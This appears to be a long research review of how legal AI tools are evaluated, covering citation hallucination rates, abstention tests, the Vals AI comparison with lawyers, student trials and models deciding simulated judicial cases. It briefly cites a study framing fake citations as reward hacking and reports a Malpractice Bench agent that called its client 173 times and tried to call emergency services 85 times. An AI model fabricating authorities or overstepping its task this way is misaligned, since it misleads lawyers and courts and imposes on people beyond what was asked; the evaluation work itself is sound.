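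The two commercial tools made opposite kinds of errors. One question was whether a state may recover overpaid food stamps from a person's unemployment benefits. Alabama's statute allows this, but Alaska has no such provision. Westlaw's tool answered yes for both and cited unrelated sections of Alaska law, while Lexis+ AI left Alabama off its list. The omission is probably worse for a lawyer, who can read the sections cited for Alaska and see that they are irrelevant but has no citation to check for Alabama.

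The commercial scores may be somewhat too low, for two reasons. Westlaw's tool accepts only 300 characters, so the researchers had to shorten each question's context. The official answers also contained mistakes. For example, the Department of Labor missed five states with programmes that let unemployed people start a business while drawing benefits. Lexis+ AI found two of the five, and both count as errors under the official key. Correcting the key raised STARA's score from 83% to 92%, but the researchers applied the corrections only to STARA, so its 83% is the score comparable with the commercial ones.

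### Research agents and an all-or-nothing standard

The statutory study scored yes/no answers, but lawyers more often need a reasoned answer with authorities, which *Legal Research Bench* requires. Drozdov and colleagues work at Vals AI, which has also compared legal AI products with practising lawyers. Fifteen attorneys wrote and reviewed the benchmark's 413 questions, spending about four hours on each. The grading checklists have 9.4 points on average and give more weight to the central legal conclusion. The whole response fails if a single citation link is dead or leads to something other than the authority claimed.

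The thirteen models all came out between February and June 2026.

| Model | Fully correct answers | Share of available marks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 42.9% | 85.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.0% | 83.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 38.5% | 85.6% |
| GLM-5.2 | 31.2% | 82.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 30.8% | 83.2% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 29.8% | 80.1% |
| GLM-5.1 | 27.6% | 76.8% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 25.2% | 78.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 23.2% | 80.9% |
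| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 20.8% | 75.4% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 15.5% | 75.3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 15.3% | 68.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 12.6% | 68.0% |

The gap between the columns is partly arithmetic, since a model that got each of nine points right 91% of the time, independently, would get all nine right only 43% of the time. Still, the omissions were often serious. Pooled across models, responses missed at least one of the highest-weighted points on 29.5% of questions.

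Bad citations explain only a small part of the failures. In 4.3% of runs, the answer contained every required point and failed only because of a citation. About 27% of runs passed, so roughly one in seven answers with every required point had a bad citation. This figure is at best a rough guide to how often the tools cite cases wrongly, because it counts broken links and leaves out bad citations in answers that also missed a point.

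Another model, GPT-5.4, did the grading. On a sample of 341 points, it agreed with the majority of three attorneys 87.4% of the time, while the attorneys agreed with one another 83.4% of the time. The scores are therefore about as reliable as a lawyer's grading, and lawyers would dispute some of them. The average pass rate differed widely by subject, with 44.2% on health law and 14.9% on family law.

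### Eight systems on European law

The evidence from Europe concerns systems that researchers built themselves. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) examined eight of them. Each paired one of two search methods, BM25 keyword search or the E5 embedding model, with one of four language models: GPT-4, GPT-5, or the smaller, open-weight Llama 3.1 8B and Mixtral 8x7B. The systems answered 149 questions in English about the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, and 168 in French about Luxembourg's civil code.

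The researchers split each answer into claims, the smallest statements that could be checked separately. They counted a claim as hallucinated if the reference material contradicted it or didn't support it. The share of answers with at least one hallucinated claim ranged from 8.3% for GPT-5 with keyword search on the civil code to 48.3% for Llama with embedding search on the GDPR. Most of these answers contained only one.

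A newer model didn't always help. With embedding search on the GDPR, GPT-5 gave faulty answers 36.2% of the time, compared with 20.1% for GPT-4. Many of GPT-5's extra errors were claims that the reference material neither supported nor contradicted. Counting only contradictions, GPT-5 had a lower error rate than GPT-4, at 5.3% compared with 11.4%.

The strict figures for the civil code need more caution. The strict rate counts only contradicted claims, which are a subset of hallucinated ones, so it should never exceed the ordinary rate. But for GPT-5 with keyword search it is 16.6%, twice the ordinary 8.3%, and it is also higher for other systems. Either the two counts rest on different comparisons, or one of them is wrong.

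To see whether the pattern held elsewhere, Das and colleagues added 142 questions that legal experts had written by hand. Questions with a false premise produced high hallucination rates. In 2024, however, the Stanford team had found the tools most accurate on such questions, and Lexis+ AI corrected the user several times. The two results may not conflict, because the commercial products may have had instructions to challenge the user, and a false premise about stealing sunlight is easier to spot than a plausible mistake about data protection. Both sets were also small, with 22 false-premise questions in 2024 and 13 in the main European benchmark. Lay users are probably the most exposed, because they are least likely to notice that a question rests on a mistake. In the European benchmark, questions written from a legal expert's point of view generally led to fewer hallucinations than those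 written from a citizen's or a civil officer's.

### Invented cases, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1

None of these studies reports how many of the cited cases were made up. Liu and colleagues measured this by having eight ChatGPT models draft legal documents and looking up the citations in CourtListener and Westlaw. They modelled the 92 prompts on real court filings that contained AI-generated errors. They counted only non-existent cases and mismatched names.

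The early GPT-3.5 models fabricated about 25% of their citations. The rate fell to 1.23% in a GPT-4o model from mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% in GPT-5.1, released in late 2025. The difference between GPT-5.1 and the best GPT-4o model is statistically significant (p = 0.001).

These small percentages add up over a whole brief. If a brief has twenty citations and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one fabricated citation is about 22% at a rate of 1.23% per citation and about 74% at 6.57%. Newer models also cite more cases per document, so the chance of a fabricated citation in a brief can rise even if the rate per citation stays the same.

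The description of the experiment doesn't mention web search, which suggests that the models wrote from memory. If so, the results overstate the risk for someone who lets ChatGPT look cases up. The experiment tested the models that ChatGPT offered free users by default. That choice makes sense because people without lawyers are likely to use those models, but stronger ones were sometimes available.

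A later, related test, *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026), ranked 33 newer models on 500 questions drawn from Thai court decisions. Each model answered from memory, and again with a tool for searching the statutes in force when the court decided the case. The search tool raised the scores of 27 models and lowered those of six.

Even with the search tool, the best model scored only 7.78 out of 10 on the Thai bar examiners' marking scheme. The score covers both reasoning and verdict, so it doesn't measure how often the model cites cases wrongly.

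Results on statutes are also a poor guide to how well models cite cases. Statutes form a closed list with regular numbering, while case law runs to millions of decisions, most of them obscure. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), an expert checked every law and precedent that models mentioned in their exam essays, and marked 66.9% of the references to precedents as hallucinated, compared with 14.8% of the references to legislation. The models tested were older ones, such as OpenAI's o3, so these rates are out of date, but the gap probably remains because case law is still harder to cite for the same reasons. There appears to be no count of invented American cases for the models of late 2026.

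### When the right case is missing

Lawyers often search for authority that doesn't exist. For example, a lawyer might want a Ninth Circuit decision excusing a late filing caused by the same combination of calendar error and computer fault as his own, and there may be none. The useful response is then for the tool to abstain, which means saying that it found no authority on the point.

*Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) measures how often models abstain when they should. American judges often follow a citation with a few words in brackets stating what the cited case held. An existing test, CaseHOLD, removes those words and offers five candidate holdings, one of them the original. Demir added a sixth option to every item, stating that none of the five was right. In 1,670 of the 5,314 items, Demir also replaced the original with a similar holding from another case, making the sixth option correct.

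When none of the holdings offered was right, six general-purpose models still chose one in 38% to 86% of items. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash did so least often and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, a much older model, most often. These were small, cheap models running at their lowest reasoning setting, so the figures are weak evidence about the strongest models. Models that give a probability for each option instead of writing text did a little better. The best of these, Jev from the company TypeSafe, wrongly chose a holding in 30% of items.

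Jev also abstained on 26.2% of the items that did have a right answer, while each general-purpose model did so on fewer than 8%. A tool can always reduce its wrong citations by answering less often, so its provider has to balance wrong citations against unnecessary abstentions. After an unnecessary abstention, a lawyer has to search again, but a wrong case may end up in a brief. Most of the tests described here count both errors as failures. The Stanford study is a rare exception because it has a separate category for incomplete answers.

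### Why the rates cannot be compared

The table shows why it would be a mistake to conclude from comparing the published rates that ChatGPT in 2024 was more reliable than Westlaw.

| Evaluation | What it tested | What it counted as an error | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magesh and colleagues | Three commercial tools, 2024 | An answer with a false statement or misgrounded citation | 17% to 33% of answers |
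| Afane and colleagues | Two commercial survey tools | A yes/no answer that differs from the official one | 36% and 42% of answers |
| Drozdov and colleagues | Thirteen research agents, 2026 | An answer that misses any point or has a bad citation | 57% to 87% of answers |
| Das and colleagues | Eight RAG systems on European law | An answer with an unsupported or contradicted claim | 8% to 48% of answers |
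| Liu and colleagues | Eight ChatGPT models, 2023 to 2025 | A citation to a non-existent or mismatched case | 1.23% to about 25% of citations |

Most of the spread comes from the unit that the researchers counted. The European study reports error rates for both claims and answers from the same systems. On the GDPR, 1.5% of claims were wrong for GPT-5 with keyword search, compared with 4.7% for Mixtral with embedding search. Their error rates per answer were almost equal, at 20.1% and 21.5%, because GPT-5 made about eighteen claims per answer and Mixtral only six. A lawyer who checks every sentence would prefer GPT-5, but one who wants short answers that are either right or wrong would have no reason to prefer it.

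Definitions vary just as much. Liu and colleagues would accept Westlaw's statement about *Robers v. United States* because the case exists under that name and reference, even though it held the opposite. *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?* (2026), a test on the GDPR and Saudi Arabia's data protection law, counts citing a real but wrong article as "fabrication". *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) wrongly describes the Stanford study as finding fabricated citations in 17% to 33% of responses. Those figures cover every false statement and misgrounded citation, and most of the Stanford team's published examples cite real sources.

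That same paper points out that a program that looks up citations can confirm only the cases in its database, so a gap in the database can make a real case look fabricated. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) reports that, of 16,263 legal citations that models produced, the checks confirmed 59.3% as real and could not settle 9.4% either way. Counting the unsettled ones as fabricated would raise the fabrication rate by more than nine percentage points. Academic citations, which have better public indexes, were unverifiable almost a hundred times less often.

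The wording of the prompt also changes the results. In the same study, legal questions produced less fabrication than the other subjects under most conditions, including when the prompt was neutral or allowed the model to abstain. When the prompt signalled that citations were expected, legal questions produced more fabrication than academic ones. The models also cited more under that prompt, giving almost two legal citations per answer, so part of the rise came from having more citations to get wrong. Liu and colleagues asked for legal documents, which require citations, so their prompts were of this riskier kind.

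### What none of them measures

None of these evaluations gives a current error rate for Protégé or CoCounsel on the open questions that lawyers ask every day. The providers could measure it, since they have both the questions and the products.

These error rates also leave out the person using the tool. A fabricated case does no harm if the lawyer looks it up and finds nothing, but a real case whose holding the tool has reversed is more likely to get through. The damage a tool does therefore depends on how often its errors survive a lawyer's check, and a tool with fewer but subtler errors could do more damage. Liu and colleagues tested whether software can catch such errors, but not whether lawyers do.

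A tool can also cite the right section of a statute but use the wrong version of it. Akarajaradwong and colleagues examined 53 legal benchmarks from 19 jurisdictions and found none that graded whether a model had used the right version. In their opening example, a Thai case from 2014, a woman claimed her dead sister's old-age payment. The court refused because the statute then excluded siblings, but parliament added them a year later. A model using today's text would wrongly decide for the woman while citing the correct section, so a test that compares only section numbers would mark the citation as right. *Legal Research Bench* reduces this problem by giving an answer date whenever the law might change.

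The largest gap in these tests is judgement. Drozdov and colleagues included only questions whose answers attorneys could agree on, because all-or-nothing grading requires this. They acknowledge that this excludes strategy, advice to clients, negotiation and drafting choices with no single right answer. An answer about the late paper could pass all these tests by citing *Pioneer* and *Ahanchian* accurately and listing the four factors, even if it didn't help the lawyer decide what to tell this judge about his calendar.

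## How do the tools compare with lawyers on questions that need context?

A tool that misses points on a checklist may still do better than a lawyer, since lawyers miss points too. Most of the tests described so far, including *Legal Research Bench*, did not have lawyers answer the same questions. The fullest comparison with lawyers is the legal research edition of Vals AI's *Vals Legal AI Report* (*VLAIR*), published in October 2025. The tools did better overall, but the lawyers led on some types of question, and Vals AI attributed their lead to context and judgement.

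### Two hundred questions

In July 2025, Vals AI tested ChatGPT and three legal research products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage, on 200 questions typical of private practice. Law firms including Reed Smith and Paul Weiss contributed the questions, each with a reference answer. A US law firm supplied lawyers experienced in legal research to answer the same questions. They had two weeks and could use anything except generative AI. Hurlburt (2025), in *Readme*, reports that the lawyers averaged 25 minutes a question, while the legal products took less than five minutes and ChatGPT answered almost at once.

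Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without being told where each came from. The tools' answers were two to three times as long as the lawyers', so graders may often have guessed the source. At least two people graded every answer, and a third checked each score of zero. Accuracy counted for 50% of the total, authoritativeness (the strength of the sources) for 40%, and appropriateness (clarity and readiness to send to a client) for 10%.

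The percentages are average marks, not shares of right answers. An answer that reached the right conclusion but contained errors serious enough to make it unreliable still earned one of the three points for accuracy. An answer lost a point for authoritativeness if it relied on a lower court when a higher one had ruled, or on a court outside the binding jurisdiction. The marks therefore partly reflect the legal weight of the cited cases, which a simple citation check ignores.

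Scott, in *AI beats lawyers at legal research, study finds*, gives the marks for each criterion.

| Criterion | Three legal products | ChatGPT | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (50%) | 80% | 80% | 71% |
| Authoritativeness (40%) | 76% | 70% | 68% |
| Appropriateness (10%) | 70% | 67% | 60% |
| Weighted total | 76% to 78% | 74% | 69% |

Accuracy accounts for about half of the gap between the lawyers and the legal products. Some of that gap arises because the lawyers tended to answer briefly. One question was whether the Federal Trade Commission has jurisdiction over nonprofit organisations or trade associations. It generally doesn't, with exceptions for groups that pursue their members' financial interests. All four tools set out the exceptions and scored between 80% and 100%. The lawyers gave the statutory definition and one ruling that wasn't authoritative, and scored 18%. The low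 mark seems fair, because a trade association asking this would need to know about the exceptions.

The lawyers had fewer scores of zero than the tools. Counsel Stack and Midpage returned nothing on seven questions between them because of technical faults. On another eighteen occasions, a tool reported that it couldn't find the right documents. When this happened to ChatGPT, it often answered from memory anyway, which sometimes earned partial marks.

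### Where the lawyers led

The ten question types included defining a term, summarising a holding, applying the law to a set of facts, explaining a court rule and surveying all fifty states. Lawyers outscored the tools on four of the ten. Vals AI suggests that the lawyers did better when a question required a deeper understanding of context, a complex review of several jurisdictions, or "judgment-based synthesis".

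Hurlburt identifies one of the four question types on which lawyers beat the tools, the 50-state survey. The other three don't include summarising, where the tools did best, or finding a case or law by its common name, where the tools also beat the lawyers. LawNext reports that lawyers were better at distinguishing similar precedents and reconciling conflicting authorities, but neither is one of the ten question types. The late-paper question would count as applying the law to facts or as explaining a court rule, and the published findings don't make clear whether lawyers or the tools did better on either.

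The evidence on context comes from a question about whether, under California law, a buyer can cancel the deal or claim triple damages "if a sponsor sells through an unlicensed broker". To a lawyer who works in finance, "sponsor" and "broker" suggest a sale of securities. The lawyers read it that way, cited the right section of the Corporations Code and scored 100%. The tools scored between 3% and 80%, because some took the question to be about real estate and some missed the right provisions.

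This is a real advantage, and it comes from knowledge of a trade's vocabulary that the question didn't supply. But once someone has recognised the subject, one section of the code answers the question, so the lawyers didn't have to weigh anything or predict what a judge would do. A user who noticed the ambiguity could also have removed it by adding the word "securities".

The evidence on jurisdictions is weaker. Scores on the fourteen questions that involved more than one jurisdiction were 14 points lower on average than on the rest. The lawyers' scores fell too, and only ChatGPT's held steady, so these results don't suggest that lawyers are especially good at such questions.

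The survey category contained a single question, about which states require hospitals to use a uniform application form for financial assistance. The lawyers scored 55%, with a correct and complete answer that cited few authoritative sources. One of the four question types the lawyers won therefore rests on this one question. Counsel Stack timed out, and Alexi summarised a secondary source without looking up each state's law. *AI Tools Surpass Lawyers in Legal Research Accuracy, Vals Report Finds* reports that Rayan Krishnan, Vals AI's chief executive, was surprised that the legal products did worse than ChatGPT here, since software can check fifty states without getting tired. Vals AI expects purpose-built survey tools to do much better, though the ones from Westlaw and Lexis+ AI did poorly when Afane and colleagues tested them.

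None of Vals AI's published examples illustrates judgement-based synthesis. Vals AI's claim about such synthesis may still be right, since research agents struggle most when they have to reconcile several sources. But a study that marks answers against a reference answer can reward judgement only where the person who wrote the reference had used it.

### How large the lead was

The tools outscored the lawyers on 150 questions. Vals AI reports that the tools led by an average of 31 points on the questions they won, and the lawyers led by an average of 9 points on those they won. Taken at face value, these numbers mean that lawyers usually do much worse than the tools, though they sometimes do slightly better.

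These margins don't match the overall scores. A 31-point lead on 150 questions and a 9-point deficit on the other 50 would put the tools 21 points ahead on average, but the actual gap is about 7. Vals AI doesn't explain in its written findings how it calculated the margins. It may have compared the lawyers with the best of the four tools on each question, which could explain the difference. The best score on each question would then average about 90%, which is plausible. That comparison would favour the tools, because they effectively had four attempts at each question and the lawyers had one. A lawyer wouldn't know in advance which of the four tools to trust, so the average gap of about 7 points is the better guide to what a single tool offers.

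### What the single-question format left out

Each tool received each question as a single prompt. Neither the tools nor the lawyers could ask for more information, and Vals AI didn't use the products' built-in workflows, which guide a user through a task. In practice, a lawyer who got an answer about real estate would correct the tool and try again. The lawyers were also limited, since they couldn't ask the client who the sponsor was. Vals AI found more mixed results when a question was vague or didn't specify which sources to consult, and thinks lawyers can supply that context without instructions. A tool that could ask clarifying questions might close some of this gap, but the study didn't test that.

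Vals AI also did some of the lawyer's work in its prompts. Because some products let users filter by jurisdiction, it added an instruction to each question, such as "Search California primary law to answer this question." Vals AI accepts that, as a result, it may not have fully tested the tools' ability to find sources. For the late paper, an instruction to search Ninth Circuit decisions would have steered a tool away from the persuasive cases that misled the trial judge in *Ahanchian*.

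The evidence is only one question, but it suggests that tools can sometimes use context to override an instruction, even without such help. Late in the grading, Vals AI discovered that the question named the wrong jurisdiction. Three of the four tools had spotted the mistake, as the lawyers had, and answered under the correct law. Vals AI dropped the question because it hadn't meant to mislead anyone.

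Fixed reference answers were a problem when the law changed. The reference for the hospital question listed three states as of March 2025 and noted that Colorado's requirement would end on July 1, around when Vals AI started collecting responses. ChatGPT named the other two states, which was arguably the better answer by then, though it cited only an article. Vals AI let graders depart from the reference where they thought it was slightly wrong or incomplete.

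The choice of participants probably affected the scores on both sides. Vals AI lets vendors withdraw before publication. LawNext reported that vLex, the maker of Vincent AI, agreed to take part and then withdrew, saying that the test didn't suit enterprise tools. Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis never entered. Vendors that expect poor scores have reason to withdraw, so the published average may overstate how well legal AI products perform as a group. Vals AI also discloses that at least one participant is its customer.

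The lawyers may have been a weak baseline. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* points out that they apparently had no strong incentive to keep digging and no supervising partner to send the work back. The pace of 25 minutes per question suggests that most of the questions were simple. Hurlburt also infers this from the times and notes that most of the prompts seem to have direct, single-point answers. Tara Waters, who led the project, told Artificial Lawyer that the study didn't include research for court filings, where public chatbots have caused the most trouble. So the study supports a fairly narrow claim, that by mid-2025 the tools answered self-contained research questions better than unsupervised lawyers working without them.

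### Other comparisons with people

Comparisons on other legal tasks give mixed results. The first *Vals Legal AI Report* (Vals AI, February 2025) covered seven tasks other than legal research. Tools beat lawyers on four that involved analysing documents and extracting information, and tied with them on building a chronology. Lawyers did better at redlining, which means marking up changes to a contract, and at research in EDGAR, the US database of company filings. LawNext reported that AI tools matched or exceeded lawyers in a benchmark study of contract drafting (*AI Tools Match or Exceed Human Lawyers in Contract Drafting Benchmark Study*, 2025).

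*Evaluating the Role of Large Language Models in Legal Practice in India* (2025) reports that models did about as well as a human expert on every task except legal research, where they invented authorities. Its evaluators also thought the models lacked lawyers' ability to vary their strategy. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested models on the written exam for members of the Polish board that hears public procurement appeals. The models could search earlier decisions, while the human candidates had only their own knowledge, but every model scored zero for its use of legal provisions. The models cited statutes that don't exist and applied real ones to the wrong points, though the examiners praised their style.

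Some of these results are probably out of date because models have improved. *AI beat law professors in 75% of blind matchups, Stanford finds* (Toohey, 2026) describes an experiment in which sixteen law professors wrote answers to 40 contract law questions and then judged answers without knowing who or what had written them. Across nearly 3,000 comparisons, they preferred the AI answer to a colleague's 75% of the time. They also flagged AI answers as potentially misleading or harmful far less often than colleagues' answers (Scottish Legal News, *Invitation to cheat*). But explaining contract law to a student is close to the core of what models are trained on, and it involves no client, so we can learn little from this result about how well AI handles questions that need context.

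Litil Labs' *Malpractice Bench* (2026) comes closer to a lawyer's ordinary working day. Eleven models handled 641 simulated client matters. Each matter began with an email that might lack its attachments or give the wrong deadline, and ran for up to 200 turns of emails, phone calls and court filings, with other AI agents playing the people involved. The model had to find out what was missing and sometimes talk the client out of a mistake. Results varied widely. A DeepSeek model assigned to review four pages called its client 173 times and tried to call the emergency services 85 times.

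Thomson Reuters (2026) argues for its own similar test, CoCoBench. One task gives the agent only an antitrust complaint against a client and asks for a memo on which defences are viable. Thomson Reuters argues that pass-or-fail scoring hides failures that an experienced attorney would notice. The company sells a competing product and did not take part in the Vals study, but its argument is consistent with that study's limitations. *Malpractice Bench* doesn't compare its models with lawyers, so it can't show whether they would handle the missing facts any better.

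### People working with a tool

All of these comparisons set a tool working alone against a person working alone, but few lawyers have to choose between the two. Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, argues in Insurance Thought Leadership's *How AI Can Significantly Improve Legal Work* that the useful question is whether lawyers with AI outperform comparable lawyers without it. A tool that beat a lawyer on every question could still make that lawyer's work worse if the lawyer stopped thinking or missed its mistakes, while one that lost every comparison could still help by saving time.

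In *AI Assistance in Legal Analysis*, Choi and Schwarcz (2023) gave students GPT-4 for law school exams. It helped with simple multiple-choice questions but not with complex essays, and the best students did worse with it. In *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024) randomly assigned students to do realistic legal tasks with or without GPT-4. Students with GPT-4 worked much faster, but the quality of their analysis improved only slightly and unevenly.

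The next generation of tools brought larger gains. For *AI-Powered Lawyering*, first circulated in 2025, Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026) recruited 127 upper-level law students from Minnesota and Michigan. Each student completed six assignments of the kind a junior lawyer gets, such as a client email, a legal memo and an analysis of a complaint. They did two without AI, two with OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, and two with Vincent AI, which uses RAG (Michigan Law Quadrangle, 2025). The researchers randomised which tool went with which assignment. LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI* (2025) reports the results.

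| | o1-preview | Vincent AI |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in quality, on four of six assignments | 10% to 28% | 8% to 15% |
| Time saved, on five of six assignments | 12% to 28% | 14% to 37% |
| Hallucinations in all the work submitted | 11 | 3 |

The tools mainly improved the clarity, organisation and professionalism of students' work. With o1-preview, students also produced deeper legal analysis in three of the six assignments, which is the best sign in the trial that a tool can help with reasoning as well as writing. Evidence on accuracy was mixed, and o1-preview improved it only when the task was confined to one supplied document. Neither tool improved the drafting of a non-disclosure agreement, the only task drawn from business deals rather than litigation.

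The hallucination counts are small. If every student finished, each arm produced 254 pieces of work, so the o1-preview arm had roughly one hallucination for every 23 pieces and the Vincent AI arm one for every 85. The 2025 version of *AI-Powered Lawyering* reported that students using Vincent AI hallucinated about as much as students with no AI. vLex's *Ready for Primetime* (2025) turned this into a claim that its tool hallucinated less than the humans. The three errors in the Vincent arm are too few to show which description is right. The trial does show that students also make such errors without AI.

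Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?* describes another trial, published in April 2026, in which Schwarcz and three Minnesota colleagues tested whether people who use AI understand the law less well afterwards. About 100 students had 75 minutes to read five sources on an unfamiliar topic, restrictions that bind later owners of personal property, and write a memo setting out the rule. Half could use Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All of them then answered six multiple-choice questions without the sources or AI. Next, still without AI, they had an hour to write a second memo applying the rule to a new client's facts, identifying weaknesses in the client's position and answering likely counterarguments. Finally, everyone had 20 minutes to revise the second memo with Gemini.

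The students who started with Gemini wrote better first memos in less time, and Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning* reports an overall improvement of nearly 60%. The researchers had predicted that these students would understand the law less well, but they didn't. They also did better on the client memo, which they wrote without AI. Of the tasks in these trials, that memo is the closest to judgement about facts. The benefit seems to have come from a better grasp of the rule, and Schwarcz told Law360 that the AI had helped participants understand the governing framework. However, the researchers chose the five sources, so the students never had to decide which authorities mattered.

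The last step went less well, and in many cases revising the client memo with Gemini under time pressure made it modestly worse. The researchers advise lawyers not to use AI when they are tired or facing artificially tight deadlines, but the lawyer with the late paper would probably use it in those conditions.

In the trials, AI also brought people's performance closer to the average. Weaker students gained most from GPT-4 in both early studies, and in the 2026 trial Gemini tended to improve the weakest work and sometimes made the strongest worse. If this holds in practice, a newcomer to the courtroom in *Ahanchian* would gain more from a tool than a lawyer who had appeared there for years.

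There appears to be no randomised trial of practising lawyers, so how the tools affect their judgement remains a guess. Their experience could help or hurt. A lawyer who has handled many late filings can spot a tool's bad answer faster than a student can, but also has more knowledge that a plausible, average answer could displace.

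## Do language models exercise discretion as judges do?

In two experiments, sitting US federal judges decided a simulated case from a full file in which the researchers varied a few details at random. Some of these details matter in law and others should not, so the decisions show which considerations influenced the judges. Posner and Saran gave the same files to language models. They note that a model calculates an answer rather than deciding a case as a person does, so "GPT-4o affirmed" is shorthand for the model's output.

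### A war crimes appeal

The first experiment starts from the trial of Momčilo Perišić, the highest-ranking officer of the Yugoslav army during the war in Bosnia. An international tribunal convicted him in 2011 of aiding and abetting crimes by the Bosnian Serb forces that his army supported. Its appeals chamber reversed the conviction in 2013 because the prosecution had not proved that he "specifically directed" his support towards the crimes.

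Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn (2016) asked 31 federal judges to decide a version of this appeal within an hour. Each judge had the agreed facts, both sides' briefs, the tribunal's statute, the trial judgment and one earlier appeals decision. About half received a precedent holding that the law doesn't require specific direction, which favours affirming the conviction. The others received one holding that it does, which favours reversal. Both were real precedents with persuasive but not binding authority.

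The researchers also varied the defendant. In one version he was a Croat who deeply regretted the violence and later helped to lead a reconciliation commission. In the other he was a Serb who ridiculed the tribunal and showed no remorse. The defendant's behaviour after the war has no obvious bearing on whether he aided crimes during it.

Spamann and Klöhn later gave the case to 91 law students. In work first circulated in January 2025, Posner and Saran gave it to OpenAI's GPT-4o 100 times, 25 for each of the four combinations. The table shows how often each group affirmed the conviction. The percentages are calculated from the gaps between groups and the regression results that Posner and Saran report.

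| Defendant | Precedent favours | Judges | Students | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathetic | Conviction | 40% | 91% | 100% |
| Unsympathetic | Conviction | 100% | 92% | 96% |
| Sympathetic | Reversal | 83% | 60% | 80% |
| Unsympathetic | Reversal | 88% | 61% | 72% |

The groups differ most where the defendant is sympathetic and the precedent favours conviction. In those cases, GPT-4o affirmed every time, 60 percentage points more often than the judges. Across both precedents, the judges affirmed 93% of the unsympathetic defendant's convictions and 56% of the sympathetic defendant's. The precedent made a significant difference to GPT-4o and the students, but sympathy did not. GPT-4o and the students decided like legal formalists, while the judges decided like legal realists.

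The written reasons would not have revealed this. Every participant had to explain the decision in a paragraph, and no judge mentioned sympathy. GPT-4o referred to precedent in 99% of its explanations, compared with 61% for the judges and 63% for the students. It never discussed policy, meaning the effect of the ruling on future conduct. Policy came up in the explanations of 16% of the judges and 63% of the students, so the students' reasons were not formalist even though their decisions were.

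Posner and Saran repeated the test on six newer models and on GPT-4o at other temperature settings, which control how random a model's output is. In twelve of the fourteen runs, the model came closer to the students than to the judges. Only GPT-4.1 came closer to the judges, at both of its temperature settings.

Google's Gemini 3 Pro was closer to the students than to the judges, but it still differed from the students by 33 points on average across the four combinations. It differed from the judges by about 60 points, and a decision-maker who always followed the precedent would differ from them by about 58. Gemini 3 Pro therefore seems to have followed the precedent almost without exception, unlike the students.

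### Choosing between Kansas and Nebraska

*Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) used a more routine case than a war crimes appeal, which few federal judges will ever hear. Daniel Klerman and Holger Spamann had given the case to 61 federal judges in 2017 and 2018. In it, Gary Rodgers was driving when his friend Beatrice Parker was badly injured, and the court had already valued her pain, disfigurement and lost enjoyment of life at $750,000. Kansas law at the time capped such damages at $250,000, while Nebraska had no cap. Each judge had fifty minutes to decide which state's law applied.

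Which state's law applies depends on where the court sits, since each state has its own way of choosing between other states' laws. Half of the versions of the case put the court in Wyoming, which has a rule that courts apply the law of the place where the accident happened. The rest put it in South Dakota, which has a standard instead. Courts there look for whichever state has the "most significant relationship" to the dispute and use its law. In two leading cases where both parties lived in the same state, South Dakota's courts had chosen that state's law. The researchers always placed the accident in one state and both parties' homes in the other, so the Wyoming rule and the South Dakota cases favored different states' laws.

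Klerman and Spamann also varied the parties' characters, making one a paramedic and the other a drug dealer, for instance. Posner and Saran ran GPT-5 on all eight versions, 25 times each. The next table combines the sympathetic and unsympathetic versions and counts a decision as following the law if it matches the answer Klerman and Spamann designed to be correct.

| Court | Law points to | Judges who followed it | GPT-5 runs that followed it |
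|---|---|---|---|
| Wyoming (rule) | Nebraska, no cap | 7 of 8 | 50 of 50 |
| Wyoming (rule) | Kansas, cap | 3 of 5 | 50 of 50 |
| South Dakota (standard) | Nebraska, no cap | 16 of 25 | 50 of 50 |
| South Dakota (standard) | Kansas, cap | 6 of 23 | 50 of 50 |
| All | | 32 of 61 (52%) | 200 of 200 (100%) |

The judges followed the law in 32 of the 61 cases, one fewer than if they had always chosen Nebraska. Sympathy had no significant effect this time on either the judges or GPT-5.

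Among the other models, Gemini 3 Pro also followed the law in every run, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 92%, GPT-4o in 90%, OpenAI's o4-mini in 79%, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick in 75%, and Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4.1 in 50%. GPT-4.1's score was very close to the judges', but it chose the parties' home state in every run, which was right for South Dakota and wrong for Wyoming. A similar score is therefore weak evidence that a model decides as judges do.

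### Attempts to prompt a model into deciding like a judge

Posner and Saran tried several ways to bring GPT-4o's decisions closer to the judges' in the war crimes case. They first asked it to predict how 25 federal judges would vote. It predicted 18 votes to affirm in three of the four combinations and 17 in the other, although the real judges' affirmance rate ranged from 40% to 100%.

Next they told GPT-4o that real judges take sympathy into account and that it should too. The average gap between GPT-4o and the judges shrank from 21 points to 18, but sympathy still had no significant effect. The gap shrank because GPT-4o stopped responding to the precedent. In its explanations, GPT-4o mentioned the defendant's good works but set them aside, in one case because they "do not mitigate the severity of his actions during the war".

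GPT-4o could describe other ways of judging. Posner and Saran gave it *The Case of the Speluncean Explorers*, Lon Fuller's 1949 story in which five judges disagree about trapped cavers who killed and ate a companion. The model predicted that two of the judges would affirm the war crimes conviction, two would reverse it and one would abstain. But when Posner and Saran told it to decide the appeal itself using each of the five philosophies in turn, it affirmed every time. When deciding as a legal realist, it gave policy reasons for the result that the precedent already required.

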